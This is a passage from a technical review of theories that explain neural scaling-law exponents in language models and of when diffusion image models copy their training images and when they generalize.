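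Simply counting how often each node follows each other node would learn the same task faster. The loss above the floor would then shrink as 1/n, an exponent of 1, as in the variance-limited regime. The transformer's exponent of 0.75 must therefore depend on how it learns as well as on the data. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest studying how the loss changes with the parameters during training, and whether power laws develop in the network's internal activations.

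They then moved in steps from random walks to real text. One dataset reproduced only the frequencies of token pairs in web text. Two others came from small transformers trained on web text, one with a single layer and one with two. All the models in the table had two layers and the same training set-up.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
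| Pairs of tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

From token pairs to web text, the model-size exponent fell by half and the data exponent by only a quarter. If the dimension of the data determined both exponents through 4/d, they would be equal and would have fallen by the same fraction.

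These results show that a power law in a language model's loss is not by itself evidence that the data lie on a manifold. They apply less to images, where pixel values vary continuously and an interpolating network can use nearby examples.

### Correlations and context in text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent without using an intrinsic dimension. They propose that more training text lets a model use words from further back.

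They start with two measurable properties of text. One is how much context helps. Let H_k be the entropy of the next token given the previous k tokens, which is the lowest loss that any model could achieve with that much context. As k grows, H_k falls towards a limit H_∞:

H_k - H_∞ ∝ k^(-γ)

The other property is how strongly tokens k places apart depend on each other. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, Cagnetta and colleagues take how often the pair occurs at this separation and subtract how often it would occur by chance. These differences form a matrix, and its largest singular value, which measures the strongest correlation, falls as k^(-β).

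With n training tokens, random sampling adds an error of order n^(-1/2) to each of these frequencies. A correlation is detectable only if it is larger than this error, so the longest separation k* that a model can learn to use satisfies

k*^(-β) ≈ n^(-1/2), and therefore k* ≈ n^(1/(2β))

If the model makes nearly the best possible use of the last k* tokens and no use of earlier ones, its loss is about H_k*. Substituting k* into the formula for the entropy gives

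loss - H_∞ ≈ k*^(-γ) ≈ n^(-γ/(2β))

So the predicted data exponent is γ/(2β).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Data needed to halve the loss above H_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 42 times |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 136 times |

They measured β by counting pairs of tokens. They couldn't measure H_k by counting because there are too many possible contexts, so they used the losses of trained language models as upper bounds. The estimate of γ therefore depends partly on the models, but GPT-2-style transformers, LLaMA-style transformers and other kinds of language model gave consistent values, which suggests that γ mainly describes the text.

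Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The learning curves had roughly the predicted slopes. The 95% confidence intervals for the measured exponents overlapped the predicted range for all eight points on WikiText, and for fits using up to ten of the first twelve points on TinyStories.

A more detailed test is to examine each context length separately. The loss with k tokens of context should start to fall at an amount of data proportional to k^(2β) and level off at a height proportional to k^(-γ). When both axes were rescaled by these factors, the curves for different k coincided almost exactly. This agreement is less likely to arise by chance than a match between two slopes.

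The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context within its reach. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 contexts of ten tokens, so a method that needed examples close to each one would require an impossible amount of text. Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods, shallow networks and simple counting to fail for this reason. They checked the assumption for their transformers at context lengths of up to 12 tokens. The remaining error at each fixed length fell faster than the overall loss, as the theory requires.

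The largest datasets in these experiments allowed the models to use only a few tens of tokens of context. Current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000, and nobody knows whether the same two power laws continue that far. In WikiText the correlations already follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, and the estimate of β comes from shorter separations. The rescaling treats H_∞ as negligible, so the objection about the irreducible loss applies here too.

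The theory does not explain the improvement on random walks. The next node in a random walk depends only on the current one, so a longer context doesn't help, and all the improvement has to come from better use of a single token.

For text, though, Cagnetta and colleagues made a prediction that could easily have been wrong. Havrilla and Liao also predict the right order of magnitude from their estimates of d, but they assume the smoothness, and other measurements of the dimension are several times higher.

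### Skills of unequal frequency

Other explanations treat learning as acquiring many separate items, such as facts or skills, some needed much more often than others. Marcus Hutter analysed a toy model of this kind in 2021. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that real prediction tasks consist of discrete skills, which they call quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently useful ones first.

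Suppose the skill of rank i is needed with a probability proportional to i^(-(1+a)). After n examples, a learner has typically met the skills whose probability is above 1/n, which are those up to rank n^(1/(1+a)). The total probability of all the rarer skills is proportional to that rank raised to the power -a. If the learner fails only on skills it has never met,

loss ∝ n^(-a/(1+a))

If a network needs a fixed number of parameters for each skill, the number of skills it can hold is proportional to its parameter count P, and its loss falls as P^(-a).

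Coverage still matters here, but it means how many kinds of example the sample includes. The number of samples needed to get an example of each kind depends on that kind's probability and not on d, as with rare regions of a manifold. Two collections of text with the same intrinsic dimension could therefore have quite different learning curves.

In this model α_P equals a, so it also predicts that the data exponent equals α_P/(1 + α_P), the same relation that Havrilla and Liao derived from the manifold. The rough agreement for Chinchilla therefore supports both accounts equally, and the GPT-type models are a problem for both.

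Researchers have proved versions of the skill account for several artificial tasks. For natural text, it is hard to identify the skills and measure their frequencies independently of the loss curve. If a is instead inferred from the loss curve, it has the same problem as a dimension calculated from an exponent. The random walks are again a counterexample to the claim that all power laws arise this way, because the frequencies of the graph's nodes and edges do not follow a power law.

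### Superposition and training steps

Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that loss depends on model size because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions. The feature vectors then cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere with each other. In a space of m dimensions, two random unit vectors have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves this interference. If the interference causes most of the loss, the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

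Superposition concerns the width of the network and gives no exponent for data. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) derive one from the mathematics of training. A language model uses the softmax function to turn its scores into probabilities. When the correct probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, the gradients that drive learning shrink as the model approaches those probabilities. They calculate that the loss above its final value falls as the -1/3 power of training time. Large language models are usually trained on each piece of text only once, so training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, and the data exponent is also 1/3. The structure of the data affects only the constant that multiplies the power law.

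The published exponent for Chinchilla is 0.28, and a later fit gave 0.37, so 1/3 is a reasonable description. Liu and Gore also fit the losses of the Pythia and Farseer model families. They fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the constants, so these fits show that the curves are compatible with 1/3, but not that other values would fit worse. They present universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

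If Liu and Gore are right, we can learn little about coverage from a language model's learning curve. More data would reduce the loss mainly because it comes with more training steps, and repeating old data should work almost as well. *DIVER-1* cites earlier work in which repeating the same data up to about four times was almost as useful as adding new data, but further repetition brought sharply diminishing returns. The success of the first few repetitions supports Liu and Gore, but the diminishing returns imply that extra steps cannot replace new examples indefinitely.

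The differences between datasets do not yet settle the question either. Barkeshli and colleagues' data exponents vary with the dataset, from 0.41 for web text to 0.75 for walks on the random graph. But Liu and Gore's argument requires the probabilities to be concentrated on a few outcomes, and each step of the walk has about 13 equally likely ones. TinyStories and WikiText come closer to meeting this requirement, and their exponents are closer to each other than to 1/3.

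### Clusters and manifolds in one model

A dataset can also contain both discrete skills and smooth manifolds. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, models this with percolation theory, which describes how randomly placed links join points into clusters. The possible inputs form a grid, and a link joins two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer at both. Within each connected cluster, a model can generalize from one example to the next.

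With few links, the data consist of many separate clusters, which correspond to the quanta of Michaud and colleagues. Above a critical density of links, one giant cluster contains most of the data, and learning resembles regression on a single manifold. At the critical density itself, the cluster sizes follow a power law. For this case Brill derives a loss with two terms:

loss ≈ A · n^(-a/(1+a)) + B · n^(-c/d)

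As before, a describes how quickly the clusters decrease in size, and c is 2 for nearest-neighbour regression and 4 for a piecewise linear network. The dimension inside each cluster is d. The first term comes from clusters the sample misses, and the second from gaps between samples in the clusters it hits. For large n, the term with the smaller exponent dominates.

If the grid has at least six dimensions, percolation theory gives a = 1 and d = 4 at the critical density. Missing clusters then give an exponent of 1/2, while gaps within clusters give 1/2 for nearest-neighbour regression and 1 for a piecewise linear network. A ReLU network's loss would therefore fall as n^(-1/2), and the intrinsic dimension would not affect the rate. Far above the critical density, the giant cluster fills the grid, d rises to the grid's dimension, and the exponent is c/d, as in the manifold theory.

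Brill tested the formulas with nearest-neighbour regression on simulated clusters, which checks the derivation but not the assumption that real data resemble a random grid. Brill expects the manifold exponent for data to be common only in datasets near or above the critical density. There is no established way to measure where a collection of photographs or text lies relative to that density.

The predicted exponent of 1/2 is close to the 0.51 that Barkeshli and colleagues measured on web text. But a piecewise linear network would have the same exponent on a single manifold of dimension 8, so we can't tell from this agreement whether the error comes from missing clusters or from gaps within a cluster.

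## When trained image generators copy and when they generalize

### Why the exact score copies

The exact score of a finite training set leads back to the training images, because the corresponding denoiser averages over those images alone. For a noisy image x and noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate,

weight of training image x_i ∝ exp(-|x - x_i|² / (2σ²))

Suppose the squared distance from x to one training image is at least 1 less than the squared distance to any other. At noise level σ = 1, that image has at least 1.6 times the weight of any other image, and at σ = 0.1 it has at least 5 × 10^21 times the weight. Sampling ends at low noise, so its last steps lead to a single training image.

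The noise level σ at which the denoiser starts to pick out a single training image depends on the intrinsic dimension d. When the data lie on a manifold, noise perpendicular to it affects all nearby training images about equally and cancels from the denoiser's weights, so only positions along the manifold matter. The denoiser averages over many images while σ is larger than the gaps between samples, which are of order n^(-1/d) for n training images, and picks out one image once σ is smaller. If the data have width 1, avoiding copies down to noise level σ therefore takes about σ^(-d) images, ignoring constants. For d = 30 and σ = 0.1, that is 10^30 images.

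With enough data, copying would do no harm, because the training set would be practically indistinguishable from the distribution. In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) calculate from Weed and Bach's bounds that about D^D samples are enough when the data fill all D dimensions. For 32 by 32 colour images, D^D is about 10^10,700. For data that fill only 30 dimensions, the same formula gives about 2 × 10^44.

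Low intrinsic dimension thus reduces the requirement enormously, but it remains far out of reach. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) cites several papers, including Achilli and colleagues (2025), that explored whether low-dimensional data could make the exact score generalize. It also cites many experiments in which the exact score failed to generalize on realistic datasets. Since trained networks do produce new images, they must be learning something other than the exact score.

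### Networks trained on different images

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested how much a diffusion model's output depends on which images it was trained on. They removed near-duplicates from CelebA, a collection of face images, and divided the rest into two sets with no images in common. They trained a network with 7.6 million parameters on each set, using images of 80 by 80 pixels, then generated images from both networks starting from the same random noise.

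| Faces in each training set | Generated images |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of training images |
| 1,000 | Similar to a training image, with some distorted regions |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same new face from both networks |

When trained on 100,000 faces, the networks also denoised new faces as accurately as their training faces. The two training sets have gaps in different places, so the networks would be very unlikely to produce such similar images if each filled its gaps differently. Pairs of smaller networks, each trained on 20,000 bedroom images at 32 by 32 pixels, also produced nearly identical images.

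Better coverage is unlikely to explain this change. Pope and colleagues' estimates of the intrinsic dimension of CelebA go up to 26. At d = 26, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 faces narrows the gaps by only about 16%, but the networks went from generating near-copies to generating new faces.

From some starting points, however, the two networks followed the same path for about half the denoising process and then produced different faces. Agreement also does not prove that the learned distribution is correct, since two networks with the same architecture could make the same mistakes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge this and treat image quality as only indirect evidence that the shared errors are small.

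The number of training images needed for a model to generalize depends on the data and the network. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites results by Zhang and colleagues in which diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 copied when they had fewer than 512 images and generalized when they had more than 16,384.

### Memorization takes time

A network that can memorize its training set does not do so immediately. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a generated image as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

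With 4 million parameters, the networks reached their best image quality after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training faces, n. Memorization began after about 300n steps, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and 10 million for 32,768. Stopping training between these two points gives a network that produces good new images. With batches of 512 and n of at least 512, each face has appeared about 150,000 times when memorization begins, each time with fresh noise.

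A larger dataset delays memorization, and not only because the network sees each image less often. When Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the whole dataset at every step, so that each image appeared equally often for every n, the delay was still proportional to n.

They attribute the delay to networks learning gradual changes in a function before abrupt ones. At low noise, the exact score changes direction abruptly between training images, while the true score varies smoothly. The network first learns a smooth function close to the true score, and only much later learns the abrupt changes that lead to copying. They derived the same two timescales for a simplified network with fixed random features. The data in that calculation fill all D dimensions evenly, so the delay does not require a low intrinsic dimension.

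Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, varied more of the training conditions on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 to 16,384 images and networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. They took memorization to begin when the loss on test images separated from the loss on training images.

| What increases | Onset of memorization | Best match to the data before onset |
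|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Size of the network | Earlier | Better |
| Images per training step | Earlier in steps, but after the same number of images | Worse |
| Learning rate | Later, if time is measured as steps times learning rate | Better |

Larger networks memorize sooner but also produce better images before they do, so the ratio of network size to dataset size cannot explain both effects. One of Marion and Wu's networks had about 45,000 parameters for each of its 2,048 training images and still generated new images for a while. Fu and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, requires the network to grow more slowly than the dataset. Marion and Wu conclude that such theorems are unlikely to explain the success of diffusion models, because ordinary networks have enough capacity to memorize. They think slow memorization largely explains why large models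 rarely copy, and that researchers should now study what networks learn before memorization begins.

### The threshold for a given network

Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, looked for the threshold between copying and generalizing on ImageNet, using 10 to 100,000 training images and networks with 6.7 million to 83 million parameters. For each network size, they fitted a critical number of training images. With far fewer images than this, nearly all the output was memorized. The memorized share fell to one half at about a quarter of the critical number, and to zero just above it.

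The critical number grew roughly in proportion to the network's width. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time to memorization is proportional to n divided by the width, so this growth would be expected if all the networks trained for the same number of steps.

As the number of training images n grew, image quality improved, then worsened, then improved again. Pai and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better. While the networks were copying, FID fell as n grew, because a larger set of copied images represents the distribution better. Just after copying stopped, FID rose, and the images were new but blurred. With still more data, the images became sharper and FID fell again.

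Pai and colleagues also fitted the curves to results from only the three smaller network sizes, then used them to predict how the largest would perform when trained on 250,000 images. As predicted, the largest network memorized none of the images, and its FID was within 15% of the predicted value.

Buchanan and colleagues offered an explanation based on model capacity and tested it on artificial data made of Gaussian clusters. A small model can use its parameters either to store some of the training examples or to describe the clusters. They proposed that training leads to whichever gives the lower training loss, and calculated the model size at which storing examples starts to give the lower loss. Trained models began to memorize at close to the predicted size.

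Whether a model copies depends on the spread of its training images as well as their number. Shi and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 32,768 CIFAR-10 images, then repeatedly trained a new model only on the previous one's output. The number of training images stayed the same, but within several rounds the models were only copying. The training images had gathered into tight clusters, and their estimated entropy correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance from generated images to their nearest training images. This correlation is partly built in, because for a fixed number of images the entropy estimate depends only on nearest-neighbour distances, and in a tight cluster even a new image is close to a training image.

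### Partial copying

A model can also copy some aspects of an image and vary others. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) proposes that a model has memorized an image if the manifold it has learned contains that image but has too few dimensions there. If real images near a certain photograph vary in 20 directions, a model that always reproduces the photograph exactly has learned a manifold of dimension 0 at that point, and a model that varies only the photograph's brightness has learned one of dimension 1. A test for exact copies could miss the second case.

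*Losing dimensions* (2024) reports that diffusion models lose these directions gradually as data become scarce, and treats this as a distinct phase between generalization and exact copying. This fits Pai and colleagues' finding that the transition spans more than a tenfold range of n.

### Why linear data need fewer samples

Some distributions can be learned from far fewer samples than it would take to cover them. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) studies data from several Gaussian distributions, each confined to its own low-dimensional linear subspace. The number of samples a diffusion model needs to learn such data grows only linearly with the intrinsic dimension d.

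A flat subspace has the same directions everywhere, so samples from one part of it also give information about the rest. Thirty independent samples from a 30-dimensional subspace through the origin determine the whole subspace, however large the gaps between them. On a curved manifold, the directions change from place to place, so each sample gives information mainly about its own neighbourhood, and the number of neighbourhoods is exponential in the intrinsic dimension d. With ten subspaces of dimension 30, a model needs a few hundred samples, provided it can group them by subspace. The paper proves that training the diffusion model is equivalent to this grouping problem, known as subspace clustering.

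Pai and colleagues calculate what happens when a model learns only the covariance of n samples from a single Gaussian distribution that fills d dimensions. If n is below d, the samples have no variance in d - n directions, and the model memorizes. If n is above d, the model generalizes, and the dependence of its output on the particular training set eventually falls as d²/(4n).

The Gaussian shape matters here as much as the linear subspace. A Gaussian in 30 dimensions has a covariance matrix with only 465 independent entries, but a general density on the same subspace can have a different value in every small region. *Score Approximation, Estimation and Distribution Recovery of Diffusion Models on Low-Dimensional Data* (2023) studies more general distributions on a linear subspace, where the error still falls at a rate that depends on d.

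Photographs do not fit the linear model well. The average of two points in a subspace is also in the subspace, but the average of two pictures of a head in different poses is a double exposure. The result still shows that intrinsic dimension alone does not determine how much data a model needs. A 30-dimensional distribution may require hundreds of samples or impossibly many, depending on how much a model can learn about other regions from samples in one region.

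### When each pixel depends on part of the image

Hunt and colleagues explain generalization by limiting how much of the noisy image can affect each output pixel. In their main example, each output pixel depends only on a square patch around it. The model compares this patch with the same patch in every training image, allowing for the noise, and calculates the probability that each training image was the source. The output is the average value of that pixel over the training images, weighted by these probabilities.

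If the patch covers the whole image, this is the exact denoiser, which copies training images. With smaller patches, different parts of the output can come from different training images, so the output can be new.

The theory asks how easily someone could guess which training image a noisy patch came from. Before seeing the patch, all n images are equally likely, and the uncertainty is ln n. Let I be the mutual information between the noisy patch and the clean image, which is the average amount by which seeing the patch reduces the uncertainty. An unrelated training image fits the patch about as well as the true source with a probability of roughly e^(-I), so the number of false matches is about

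n · e^(-I)

With 50,000 training images, ln n is 10.8. If I is 8, about 17 other images also fit the patch, and the model averages over them. If I is 13, the expected number of false matches is about 0.1, so the source is usually the only match and the model copies its pixel. The boundary is

I = ln n

Hunt and colleagues prove this in two parts. The first uses Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete information, to show that a perfect guess requires I to be at least ln n. The second shows that the remaining uncertainty is ln n - I when I is below ln n, and zero when I is above it. The second part holds in the limit of many training images and high-dimensional patches, under a condition on how quickly extreme probabilities become rare.

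A test of this prediction used 5 by 5 patches from CIFAR-10, CelebA and two artificial distributions. As the noise decreased, the uncertainty fell and then levelled off at zero, as predicted. The results for the artificial data could be compared with calculated values of I, but for the photographs there was only an upper bound on I, calculated from the covariance of the pixels.

The largest patch that avoids copying depends on the noise. At high noise, each pixel contributes information of order 1/σ², so a patch of side L contributes about L²/σ². Setting this equal to ln n gives a critical side of about σ√(ln n). At fixed noise, doubling the side requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 images to 10^16. The patches have to shrink as generation proceeds and the noise decreases, so the model can arrange the whole image at the start but only small neighbourhoods by the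 end.

The best patch size is generally close to the critical one. In one test at σ = 1, patches of side 7 worked best. Patches of side 5 contained too little information to denoise either a training image or a new one well. Patches of side 15 restored the training image perfectly but the new one poorly.

### Comparison with trained networks

Hunt and colleagues compared the images generated by this model with those from two kinds of trained network, U-Nets and diffusion transformers, on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They started all the models from the same noise so that they could compare individual images. The median r² was about 0.85 to 0.93. Agreement peaked after about 10 to 30 passes through the training data and then slowly declined. Networks trained on two separate halves of the data also produced similar images at this stage, as in the experiments of Kadkhodaie and colleagues.

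This agreement is unusually detailed for a model with no trained network. But large light and dark areas account for much of the variance in pixel values, so a high r² does not guarantee that the details match. The later decline also means that patches do not fully describe a network after longer training. Hunt and colleagues say their theory leaves out other effects of architecture and training, such as a possible preference for linear functions.

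### How the data requirement grows with image size

Small patches prevent copying, but they have to be large enough to denoise well. Hunt and colleagues estimate the necessary size from the spatial frequencies in photographs. The power at frequency k typically falls as k^(-(2-ε)), where ε is between about 0.1 and 0.3. A denoiser needs to use the frequencies at which the image is stronger than the noise, and this requires a patch of side

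L ∝ σ^(2/(2-ε))

To avoid copying, L must be no larger than about σ√(ln n). Combining the two conditions shows that ln n must be at least of order L^ε. The largest patch the model could need is the whole image, so for images of side L the number of training images must grow as

n ~ exp(L^ε)

up to a constant in the exponent. If 10,000 images are enough at a side of 32 pixels, the formula gives the following requirements at a side of 1,024:

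| ε | Images needed at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 450,000 |
| 0.2 | 100 million |
| 0.3 | about 200 billion |

If ln n had to grow in proportion to the number of pixels, 10^4096 training images would be needed. Locality therefore greatly reduces the number required, but the estimate is sensitive to ε. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also found, in experiments on images with sides of 20 to 160 pixels, that larger images need more training data, but that the amount grows more slowly than image size.

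The calculation includes only the correlations that a linear denoiser can use. A good portrait also needs matching eyes and a consistent direction of light, and the power at each frequency does little to determine either. The formula therefore gives how much data a patch-based model needs to denoise reasonably well without copying, but learning the whole distribution may take more.

### Locality and intrinsic dimension

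Hunt and colleagues' criterion includes the manifold threshold as a special case. If each pixel depends on the whole image and the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold, the mutual information grows like d ln(1/σ) as the noise level σ shrinks. Setting this equal to ln n gives σ = n^(-1/d), the same gap width as in the earlier calculation for the exact score.

For a smaller patch, the dimension of the patch takes the place of d. Cropping images cannot increase the number of directions in which they vary, and usually reduces it. In Fefferman and colleagues' example, patches of 3 by 3 pixels lie near a two-dimensional surface. With 100,000 images and data of width 1, copying begins at a noise level of about 0.64 if the dimension is 26, 0.1 if it is 5, and 0.003 if it is 2, ignoring constants. A network that applies the same rule at every position also has more examples, because it can learn from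 patches all over each image.

The dimension of the whole image then becomes less important. Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed this by rearranging the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random rearrangement for every face. This preserves the distances between images, and therefore the intrinsic dimension, the reach and the gaps between samples. The best possible denoiser would do equally well, since it could put the pixels back in order first. But the trained network did much worse, because neighbouring pixels no longer came from the same part of the face.

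A network can also fall short of the ideal denoiser when the data have a low intrinsic dimension. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 images of disks that varied in position, size and two brightness levels, so d = 5. At low noise, the ideal denoiser preserves changes in these five directions and removes all others. The network preserved the five but also kept noise in some other directions, and the number of these extra directions rose as the noise decreased.

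The same kind of network did better on images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries. These images have no fixed low dimension, because finer detail appears as the noise decreases and the number of directions above the noise keeps growing. The network's denoising error still fell at close to the best possible rate. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the network preserved wave-like patterns that followed the edges and smooth areas of each image. Such patterns suit these images, and apparently photographs too, but are not ideal for the disks.

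In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) reaches related conclusions for other models. Very wide convolutional networks avoid the curse of dimensionality if the target depends on small neighbourhoods, because they adapt to the size of those neighbourhoods. For artificial data built from parts that are themselves made of smaller parts, the number of samples a diffusion model needs grows as a power of the ambient dimension D rather than exponentially. Assembling images from parts could therefore help explain how a model produces consistent large structures, which small patches alone cannot explain.

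### How fast image quality improves

If networks avoid the slow rates of manifold theory, their output should improve quickly with more data. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* estimates how quickly from published scaling results for diffusion transformers. FID fell as the -0.234 power of computation, while the best number of training samples grew as its 0.4319 power. Dividing the first exponent by the second gives

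FID ∝ n^(-0.54)

The paper compares this with a minimax rate for total variation distance, using a low estimate of 19 for the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet. The table adds the corresponding W1 rate from Tang and Yang's formula.

| Measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| FID, from published scaling results | 0.54 | 3.6 times |
| W1, minimax rate for d = 19, s = 2 | 0.13 | about 200 times |
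| Total variation, minimax rate for d = 19, s = 2 | 0.09 | about 2,900 times |

The exponent of 0.54 describes improvement when data, network size and training all increase with computation. It does not isolate the effect of data, so the comparison is weaker evidence against manifold theory than it looks.

FID is also much simpler than W1, because it compares only the means and covariances of a fixed set of image features. Errors in these averages shrink as n^(-1/2) in any dimension, and FID depends on their squares. A model that returned training images at random would therefore have an FID that fell roughly as 1/n once n was well above the number of features, while its W1 distance fell only as n^(-1/d). Marion and Wu found a similar problem in practice, where FID was almost the same whether they compared the generated images with the training set or the test set, even as the network began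 to copy.

*Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* also cites earlier measurements of the loss of image models. The part of the loss above its floor fell as n^(-0.30) for images with 64 coordinates and n^(-0.26) for images with 256. Halving this part therefore took about 10 times as much data for the smaller images and 14 times as much for the larger ones. If the exponent were inversely proportional to the ambient dimension D, it would have been four times smaller for the larger images. Unlike FID, these losses worsen when a model copies its training set, but they are not distances between distributions either.

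The paper's own explanation is that real distributions may be very unlike the hardest cases. If they come from a "sparse" prior, one that puts most of its weight on relatively few possibilities, the average error is of order √(k/n), up to logarithmic factors, where k measures how sparse the prior is. The value of k can depend on the intrinsic dimension, but the exponent of 1/2 does not. The proof assumes that the learner knows the prior exactly, so it does not explain how a network could learn it from images.
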